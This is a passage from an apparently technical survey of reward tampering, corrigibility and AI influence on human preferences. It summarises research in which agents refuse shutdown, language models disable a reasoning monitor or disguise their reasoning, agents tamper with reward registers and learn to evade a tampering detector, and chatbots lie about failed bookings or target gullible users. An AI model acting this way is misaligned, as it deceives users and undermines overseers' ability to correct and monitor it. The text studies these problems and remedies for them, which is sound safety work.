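The robot in the earlier example has time to bring three rocks or one diamond, and its user answers a plain question correctly 90% of the time. If the robot planned with its current reward function, which is split evenly between rocks and diamonds, and ignored any change to it, it would expect a reward of 1.5 whether or not it asked, so it would have no reason to ask. If it held only the learning process fixed, it would expect 1.8 from asking, as the Bayesian robot did. It would gain nothing by rewriting the process so that every answer means "rocks", because it would still score the results with the original process.

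Programmers who mean to build an agent that plans to learn can easily build a TI-ignoring agent by accident. This happens if they compute a best guess at the reward function from the data so far and score all future plans with it, which Everitt and Hutter warn may be tempting.

The combined agent doesn't resist users who replace its learning process, so users can recover from a bad likelihood as well as from a bad default policy. Everitt and Hutter suggest this but don't support it with a separate theorem or an experiment.

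### False inputs

An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function can still gain by corrupting the function's inputs. In another version of rocks and diamonds, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the camera image by stepping on a certain tile, as if it had taped a picture to the lens. It gets the highest reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The reward function never changes, so evaluating plans with the current one doesn't discourage this.

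Everitt and Hutter's remedy, which builds on Hibbard's, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped pictures to its own lens can still work out that the real diamond hasn't moved. However, those beliefs come from a predictive model that may change. The model might at first represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), then as (0.1, 0.9) after further training. If the reward function uses the first number as the probability of success, the same belief now produces a much lower reward.

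The agent can again foresee such a change or ignore it. A TI-considering agent may try to prevent further training of its predictive model, or to have its reward function adjusted to match the changed model. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to do either if its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private. In both cases, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can score well by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets.

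### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

A TI-ignoring agent treats all changes alike, so it accepts a user's correction but doesn't guard against an accidental one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a reward that distinguishes between them. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates made through channels the designers designated. The transformation turns an ordinary goal $G$ into a corrigible one in three steps.

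1. The designers let the agent refuse designated updates at no cost. Every action $a$ now has two versions: $a_0$, which refuses any update that arrives during the action, and $a_1$, which accepts it.
2. For each action, the agent predicts $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the total discounted reward by the original goal if it takes the action, refuses updates and goes on pursuing $G$.
3. The agent receives this prediction as an immediate reward for choosing the action, whether it refuses or accepts updates. It gets a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting, and its discount factor is 0, so it cares only about the immediate reward.

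The new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button off the route disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 8 by the direct route and 6 via the button, shutting down is worth 0, and the tile triggers a request 90% of the time. With $\delta = 1$, the values are as follows.

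| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | **8** | 8 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 0.8 | **9** |
| Push the button first, refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Push the button first, accept shutdown | 6 | 7 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers only forbid refusal, it compares 0.8 with 6 and pushes the button. If they give it a large enough reward for each shutdown, it has reason to go back over the tile until it triggers one. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown. Pushing the button would waste time because the prediction already assumes that the agent can refuse without penalty. The bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one.

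Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is *basic*, meaning that it doesn't value having any particular goal for its own sake. An agent with the transformed goal also loses no performance before the first update request, provided that an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. These conditions closely resemble those for TI-ignoring agents, which need state-based and private reward functions. Unlike TI-ignoring agents, the transformed agent still has a reason to prevent changes that don't come through designated channels, since its prediction assumes only that it can refuse those that do.

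The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters the reward function comes too late to raise the reward for that action. The agent doesn't care about later rewards, so it has no reason to alter the function to raise those either.

### Tests of the transformation

Hudson's first experiment extends the example to two shutdown tiles, only one of which belongs to a designated channel. Each tile shuts the agent down 90% of the time, and each has a button that disables it. Hudson trained 64 agents of each of five kinds. When both tiles were active, the agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum of 90%. Each of the other four kinds did so in less than 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse pushed the button that disables the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

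The comparison is less informative for agents that Hudson rewarded for shutting down. One kind received 128 for an accepted shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet it refused the designated shutdown in 75% of runs. It had clearly not learned what was best for it, so we can infer little from the result about how a well-trained agent would respond to such a reward. The agents had also started by practising good routes that Hudson chose for them, which made the task easier than if they had had to find the routes themselves.

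In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Standard agents refused nearly every update. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces of it in the setting with the most fruit, compared with 7.82 for the standard agents. In that setting, about 98% of agents with the transformed goal accepted an update, as did 96% of agents offered a large reward for accepting. Where fruit was scarce, acceptance was 95% with the transformed goal and 74% with the large reward.

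The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it detected an exploit. When the prompt mentioned a command for disabling the monitor, the models used it in 73% of cases on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. It also reduced the models' attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%, although they exploited the tests about as often as before.

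The language-model experiment is weak evidence for the transformation itself, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without actually disabling it. A model that follows instructions would therefore leave the monitor on, whatever incentives a transformed reward might create in training. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to produce more robust behaviour than a prompt, but the experiment doesn't test this.

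The incentives also have gaps. If the button lay on the shortest route, the agent could push it without a detour and might do so, so designers have to make sure that every way of blocking updates reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. In complex environments, the agent has to learn its predictions of $Q_G$, and a predictor trained for accuracy may steer the agent towards actions whose outcomes are easier to predict. Hudson suggests making two predictors compete so that neither gains from this. An extension of the transformation penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist updates, but it assumes that the designers know which actions create them.

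### Mistakes before the correction

None of these methods makes the current reward function correct. In rocks and diamonds, a TI-ignoring agent that the user hasn't yet corrected gathers rocks as efficiently as it can, and so would a transformed agent with the same starting goal. With either agent, people must still find the mistake, work out the right correction and deliver it in time. Hudson notes that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or unintentionally block the update while doing something else. An agent that accepts every authorised update will also accept a bad one, so it matters who controls the designated channels.

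These agents also don't prepare for corrections they could easily predict. Suppose the quickest way to bring the rock is to shove the diamond into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, and going around the diamond takes one more turn. A TI-ignoring agent shoves the diamond into the corner even if it knows the user will ask for diamonds on the next turn. It plans as if its reward function will keep rewarding rocks, so the coming request doesn't change how it values the plan. An agent that was unsure which object the user wanted, and planned to find out, could have a reason to take the extra turn.

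## When the person's preferences themselves can change

The remedies so far assume one intended reward function, such as the user's lasting wish for diamonds in the rocks and diamonds example. But real users change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

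Ordinary reward modelling does not account for changes in a person's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that preferences can shift even while a person labels a long series of examples, but that the model treats the labels as independent.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state. This covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what the agent does. An action can change the person as well as the world, so the process needs a probability for each combination of next states:

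$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step of the run, including steps at which the person is in a different state. For example, someone may feel strongly today about how an AI should treat them if they ever joined a cult.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it.

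| Who judges the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy depends on whether we use natural Bob's scores or converted Bob's. It is always best to do nothing under natural Bob's scores, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, and always best to show him conspiracy theories under converted Bob's scores.

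Better learning wouldn't resolve this, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows both reward functions and how its actions change Bob. A Bayesian agent that infers what people want could be certain of every number in the table and still not know which row to maximise.

### Converting Bob and keeping him converted

One natural choice is to score each step by the reward function that the person has at that step. Over a run of $H$ steps, this *real-time reward* is

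$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have nearly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If Bob starts in his natural state, converting him gives a reward of -100 at the first step, while he still objects, and +100 at every later step.

| Steps in the run | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
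|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | −100 |
| 2 | **20** | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | **100** |
| 10 | 100 | **800** |

Changing Bob's preferences benefits the agent over three or more steps. The formula has the same form as the future-reward objective, under which an agent gains by flipping the tiles that store its reward parameters. Here the parameters are in Bob's head, where designers can't isolate or encrypt them.

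The designers could instead score every step by the reward function Bob had at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$. The system then leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovers by chance, it converts him again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning a reward model once and then training an agent on it can have this effect. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward model from a client who endorsed his unhealthy thought patterns at the time might keep encouraging them. Retraining the model from time to time may not help, because a client who is locked in will give the same answers again.

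The problem also affects agents that evaluate plans with their current reward function. If the agent takes that function from Bob and replans at every step, the initial reward method becomes essentially the TI-ignoring method, which plans as if the reward function will never change. If Bob recovers on his own, the agent accepts the change, because it then plans with natural Bob's scores. But as long as Bob is a conspiracy theorist, the agent acts to keep him one, even though he would return to his natural state if it did nothing. A TI-ignoring agent's willingness to accept corrections is less useful if its own actions keep the user from wanting to make any.

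Scoring by initial preferences can also drive a person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He doesn't pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him, even though his new reward function assigns −10 to each step. The assistant would do the same however negative that number was.

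### Can the numbers settle it?

A defender of real-time reward might accept the conversion, arguing that if converted Bob really gains 100 at each step and natural Bob would have gained only 10, perhaps Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare them between a person's different selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

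They also construct a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against what both selves prefer. A person's original self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and their influenced self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence, so both prefer inaction by 5. In a three-step run, inaction throughout earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. The agent therefore influences the person at every step but the last.

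Letting natural Bob strengthen his objection to match the length of the run wouldn't help either, because converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

Two cases with the same rewards can also seem to call for different actions. Suppose that Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once energised, she assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. Her table is the same as Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge her and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule that takes only the states, transitions and rewards as input can do both. Carroll and colleagues largely accept the objection that the table must be leaving out whatever makes the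 cases different, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards.

Someone who favours direct inference could argue that Bob has a single, fixed reward function and that the conversion only distorts what he says he wants. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether people have such a "true" reward function but don't expect anyone to be able to recover it. That would require either an accurate model of how each bias distorts a person's feedback or a way to put the person in a state of mind where their feedback is unbiased. If designers give an agent a likelihood under which converted Bob's answers carry no information about what he wants, they have already decided that his preferences before the conversion are the ones that count.

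### Longer and shorter horizons

Converting Bob benefits the system only after three steps, so one might try to prevent it by making the system plan only one or two steps ahead. Researchers have disagreed about whether short planning horizons reduce or increase the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues show that both can happen.

They count an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have if the agent had done nothing. Their theorem covers finite, deterministic problems with two reward functions, where a particular action changes the person permanently from one to the other. If some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then maximising real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon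 is long enough. This is because bringing about the change takes a fixed number of steps, so only a limited amount of reward is lost, while the gain grows with every further step. The same reasoning applies to Bob, although the theorem strictly doesn't, because his conversion is reversible.

The condition is weak. It doesn't require the person to welcome the change beforehand, only to give higher scores afterwards.

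Shortening the horizon can remove this kind of incentive but reveal others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but later makes them disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender that plans only one step ahead therefore serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead serves ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons for this reason. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn that addicting its users increases its reward.

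The incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, the agent has to commit to influencing a person or leaving them alone. Leaving them alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 each step after that and eventually becoming negative. Influence gives a lower total than leaving the person alone over five steps (4 against 5), a higher total over six to fifteen steps (10 against 6 at six, 19 against 15 at fifteen), and a lower total again from sixteen onwards (15 against 16 at sixteen).

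It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose videos one at a time, each time picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results and the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the same policy as full reinforcement learning. It then plans for the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted.

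### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which reward functions should count. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that $R_\theta$ gives step $t$, and $\pi_0$ is a policy of inaction.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Verdict | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Permits undesirable influence | Converts Bob if the run has at least three steps |
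| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Permits it even more freely, since earlier objections don't count | Converts Bob even in a run of one step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Causes lock-in, and can still permit influence | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(t)$ | Permits influence that the person's natural preferences favour | Pushes Derek into poetry |
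| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies under which $\theta$ develops as it would under $\pi_0$ | Too cautious | Can't nudge Diana, even if she would benefit |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ at each step separately | Permits influence and limits what the agent can do | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on designers choosing well, and can still permit influence | Converts Bob if they choose converted Bob |
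| ParetoUD | No single total: see below | Too cautious | Does nothing for Diana |

Final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare responses after reading them. A response can score well by flattering the reader or hiding information, because what the reader thought beforehand doesn't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the match is loose, and the same training also resembles myopic reward in some ways.

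Their own proposal is *ParetoUD*, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction. ParetoUD picks one of these policies such that any other that scores higher on one reward function scores lower on another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible future selves disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. With Bob or Diana, every alternative to inaction is worse according to one of the two reward functions, so the AI does nothing.

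Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. Their examples are enough to prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Several of the verdicts are also moral judgements, as Carroll and colleagues say of their own ratings. Privileged reward might work well in one narrow setting, but the problem is harder for an assistant or a social network that has to handle both cases like Bob's and cases like Diana's.

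### Giving no credit for influence

Another approach is to let the agent's actions affect the person but give it no credit for those effects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into a robust part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example.

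Rewards can depend on an action through several causal paths. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that don't pass through $Z$. To score an action $a$, the agent works out the values $Z_{\bar a}$ that the delicate state would have had under a default action $\bar a$. It then computes the reward it would expect from $a$ if $Z$ took those values:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a},$$

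where $\pi$ is the policy it expects to follow afterwards. In the causal diagram, this removes the arrows that lead into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. No path then runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental incentive to control $Z$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and a standard agent pushes them into a river to get past. If the person's position is treated as a delicate state, the agent scores its plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it expects the short way to remain blocked and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate state but has no motive to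 cause them.

The same method would protect natural Bob. If the system scores its plans by assuming his preferences will develop as they would under inaction, showing him conspiracy theories lowers a plan's score by 100 at every step instead of only at the first. But much depends on the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues show that their framework includes several earlier remedies, which differ mainly in the baseline they use. Counterfactual reward learning uses what would have happened under a default policy. Current-reward-function evaluation keeps the delicate state fixed at its present value, which results in lock-in again if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist.

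A recommender can still change users' preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users gradually became more interested in whatever they saw. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. The path-specific versions calculated these scores as if users' preferences had followed a baseline. Preferences drifted less than without the method, with little loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not the recommender gains from it.

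The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they describe how these beliefs could prove unstable, for instance if the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise them. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as incentives for influence, partly because many real settings look unstable.

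There are practical obstacles too. Over more than one time step, designers can't identify the path-specific effects from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to draw the causal diagram, at least partly observe things like beliefs, and decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this last decision a complicated ethical one.

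### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that AI systems will influence people whatever their designers do. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including with whoever asks about those preferences. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures contain the same information. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints on how it changes that person.

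| Constraint | What it asks of the agent | What designers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values below a limit | A measure of conflict and the limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's dissatisfaction, looking back from the end, below a limit | A way to predict dissatisfaction, a date for the judgement and the limit |
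| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | The baseline, a measure of distance, and limits per step and in total |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate | A standard of evidence and a list of the relevant beliefs |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep the person's options open when it is unclear what they want | A measure of how much control the person has over their future |

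These constraints use information that the reward table lacks, and some of it helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity rules out converting Bob but not nudging Diana to exercise. Reflective endorsement doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Bob will approve of his conversion once he has been converted. Final reward has the same weakness, so the other constraints have to rule out cases like his.

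Bounded influence also misses some changes in preferences, as unriggability does. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the *average* preferences that two policies would lead to. An agent could therefore push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right at random, with equal force, and its measured influence would be zero. Comparing whole distributions of preferences, as Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective does, would detect the change.

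Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, without an algorithm or an experiment, and acknowledge that the baseline, limits and measures all involve normative choices. They fairly criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. Their claim that inaction always satisfies the criterion is too strong, however. In Taylor's case, encouraging either career is better than inaction by every reward function, so the criterion excludes inaction.

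*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) makes a narrower proposal that avoids most of these choices by assuming a fixed ground-truth reward function. It studies how to influence the preferences people state so that they fit the model RLHF uses to interpret them. One can judge an influence on people's answers by whether it brings the learned function closer to the true one, but in Bob's case there is no agreed function to compare against.

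### When people want to be changed

Much of the work on this problem tries to remove every incentive to influence people, but people often pay to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A good music teacher will bring a student to love pieces that the student may not care for at first. A therapist who only served the preferences a client arrived with would fail many clients. Kanwal and Tran add that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. In their earlier research, students' educational preferences partly reflected mistaken folk theories, and correcting the theories changed the preferences.

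These cases are a reason not to treat inaction as a neutral standard. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing an AI's influence with no intervention helps to limit manipulation, but they say it works badly when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. It can also be unclear what inaction means. A recommender has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

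None of this makes it safe to let an agent decide which changes are good for people. An agent that maximises final reward could describe Bob's conversion as education, and Bob, once converted, would agree. Teachers and therapists also work under limits that the reward tables don't represent, such as the need for consent and the student's or client's freedom to leave. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express what a person thinks about changing from one cognitive state to another, and they suggest adding this. Diana, for example, may have signed up for the trainer because she knew she would resist when tired. That would be a good reason to nudge her, but Bob never gave anyone a similar reason to convert him.

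## What experiments with trained systems show

The agents in the theorems know how their goals will develop, and they compute the policy with the highest value. Training only makes a neural network more likely to repeat whatever got a high score. A network can therefore learn to steer its feedback without foreseeing anything, if it happens to try a way of doing so and training reinforces it. It can also miss a way that would raise its score because it never tries it. When a trained system changes the feedback that defines its reward, this shows that training favours the change, but not that the system planned it.

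### Rewards stored in movable blocks

DeepMind's REALab platform stores the reward inside the simulated world, in a *register* made of two blocks, a base and an offset. The agent receives a number equal to the distance between the blocks along one axis. At each step, the simulator works out the true feedback and positions the offset block to record it. The agent can push or carry either block. Moving the offset block corrupts one reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading, because the simulator keeps positioning the offset block relative to where the base originally stood. A register can represent a human who gives feedback, and moving a block then corresponds to changing the person's preferences or answers.

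*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with agents trained on this platform. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

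A standard agent, which learned from the register, tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent that directly received the true rewards earned 14.8. It still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since it had nothing to gain by moving them.

The standard agent corrupted the feedback on its way to the learner, without changing the reward function or its input. In a system that fits a reward model to such feedback, the same action would influence the evidence the model is learned from. The agent used a form of Q-learning, which has no explicit world model to plan with, so we can explain its tampering as reinforced behaviour.

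### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

In Uesato and colleagues' remedy, the agent learns from *approval*, a rating of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest current rating, so it gets no credit for reaching a place where it could tamper later. The remedy also *decouples* the rating from the agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

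Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads next. If the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Now let $p$ be the probability that the agent tampers at this step. With decoupling, a question about work gets an average rating of $1 + 10p$, and a question about tampering gets $10p$. Tampering raises both averages equally, so work stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

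The same cancellation gives the proof for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts an action's probability in proportion to its rating. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true rating of action $k$ in state $s$, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi$ the policy. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

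The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on the action the agent carries out, and the agent draws that action independently of $k$. One factor, the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves the update that uncorrupted ratings would have produced.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, and it fails for an action that raises only its own rating. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, those ratings would still average $10p$, but ratings of work would stay at 1, so training would favour tampering once $p$ exceeded 0.1. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suggest that a similar guarantee might hold if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions, which fits this example.

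They tested approval with and without decoupling, using two learning algorithms.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Receives true rewards directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
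| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came from approval. Without decoupling, the approval agents tampered when a register lay on their way to the apples but didn't seek one out, much as a TI-ignoring agent neither seeks nor avoids the user. Decoupling then reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to the accidental rate. Uesato and colleagues warn that short-sighted training may help less in other tasks, particularly where one high-level action can start a long series of steps that includes tampering. A later method, *MONA* (2025), also trains an agent only on the reward for its next action, with that reward based on approval of the action's longer-term value.

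The detector was a network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. It subtracted reward when it suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. It caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

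The supervisor in these experiments was unusually good because its approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and collected new conversations with the updated version.

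In one setting, a chatbot trained on user ratings tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to make the user doubt that the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users describe a temptation such as gambling or drug use and rate the chatbot highly if it encourages them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model behaved well in nearly all of these settings.

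The researchers then made most users in the second setting sensible, so that only "gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. They also gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Because it could tell the groups apart, it could encourage gameable users without losing reward from the others. The size of the gameable group therefore affects how often the chatbot can practise on them, but not which behaviour scores best.

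The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't call them gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and learned faster than with the original notes. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

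These experiments test influence on the evidence, although in most of them the chatbot exploits a user's existing weaknesses instead of changing the user. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than feedback tampering. In the setting closest to the theory, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user tries it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. Its advice changed the state in which the user gave feedback, as in Everitt and Hutter's causal path for feedback tampering. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out well so reliably.

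Two obvious safeguards didn't solve the problem. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the damage. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently on these tests from the original.

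Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour in three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters. Their users were all simulated, but they cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. An annotator is usually harder to target than a user, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer. We still don't know how many real users would reward the kinds of harm in these simulations.

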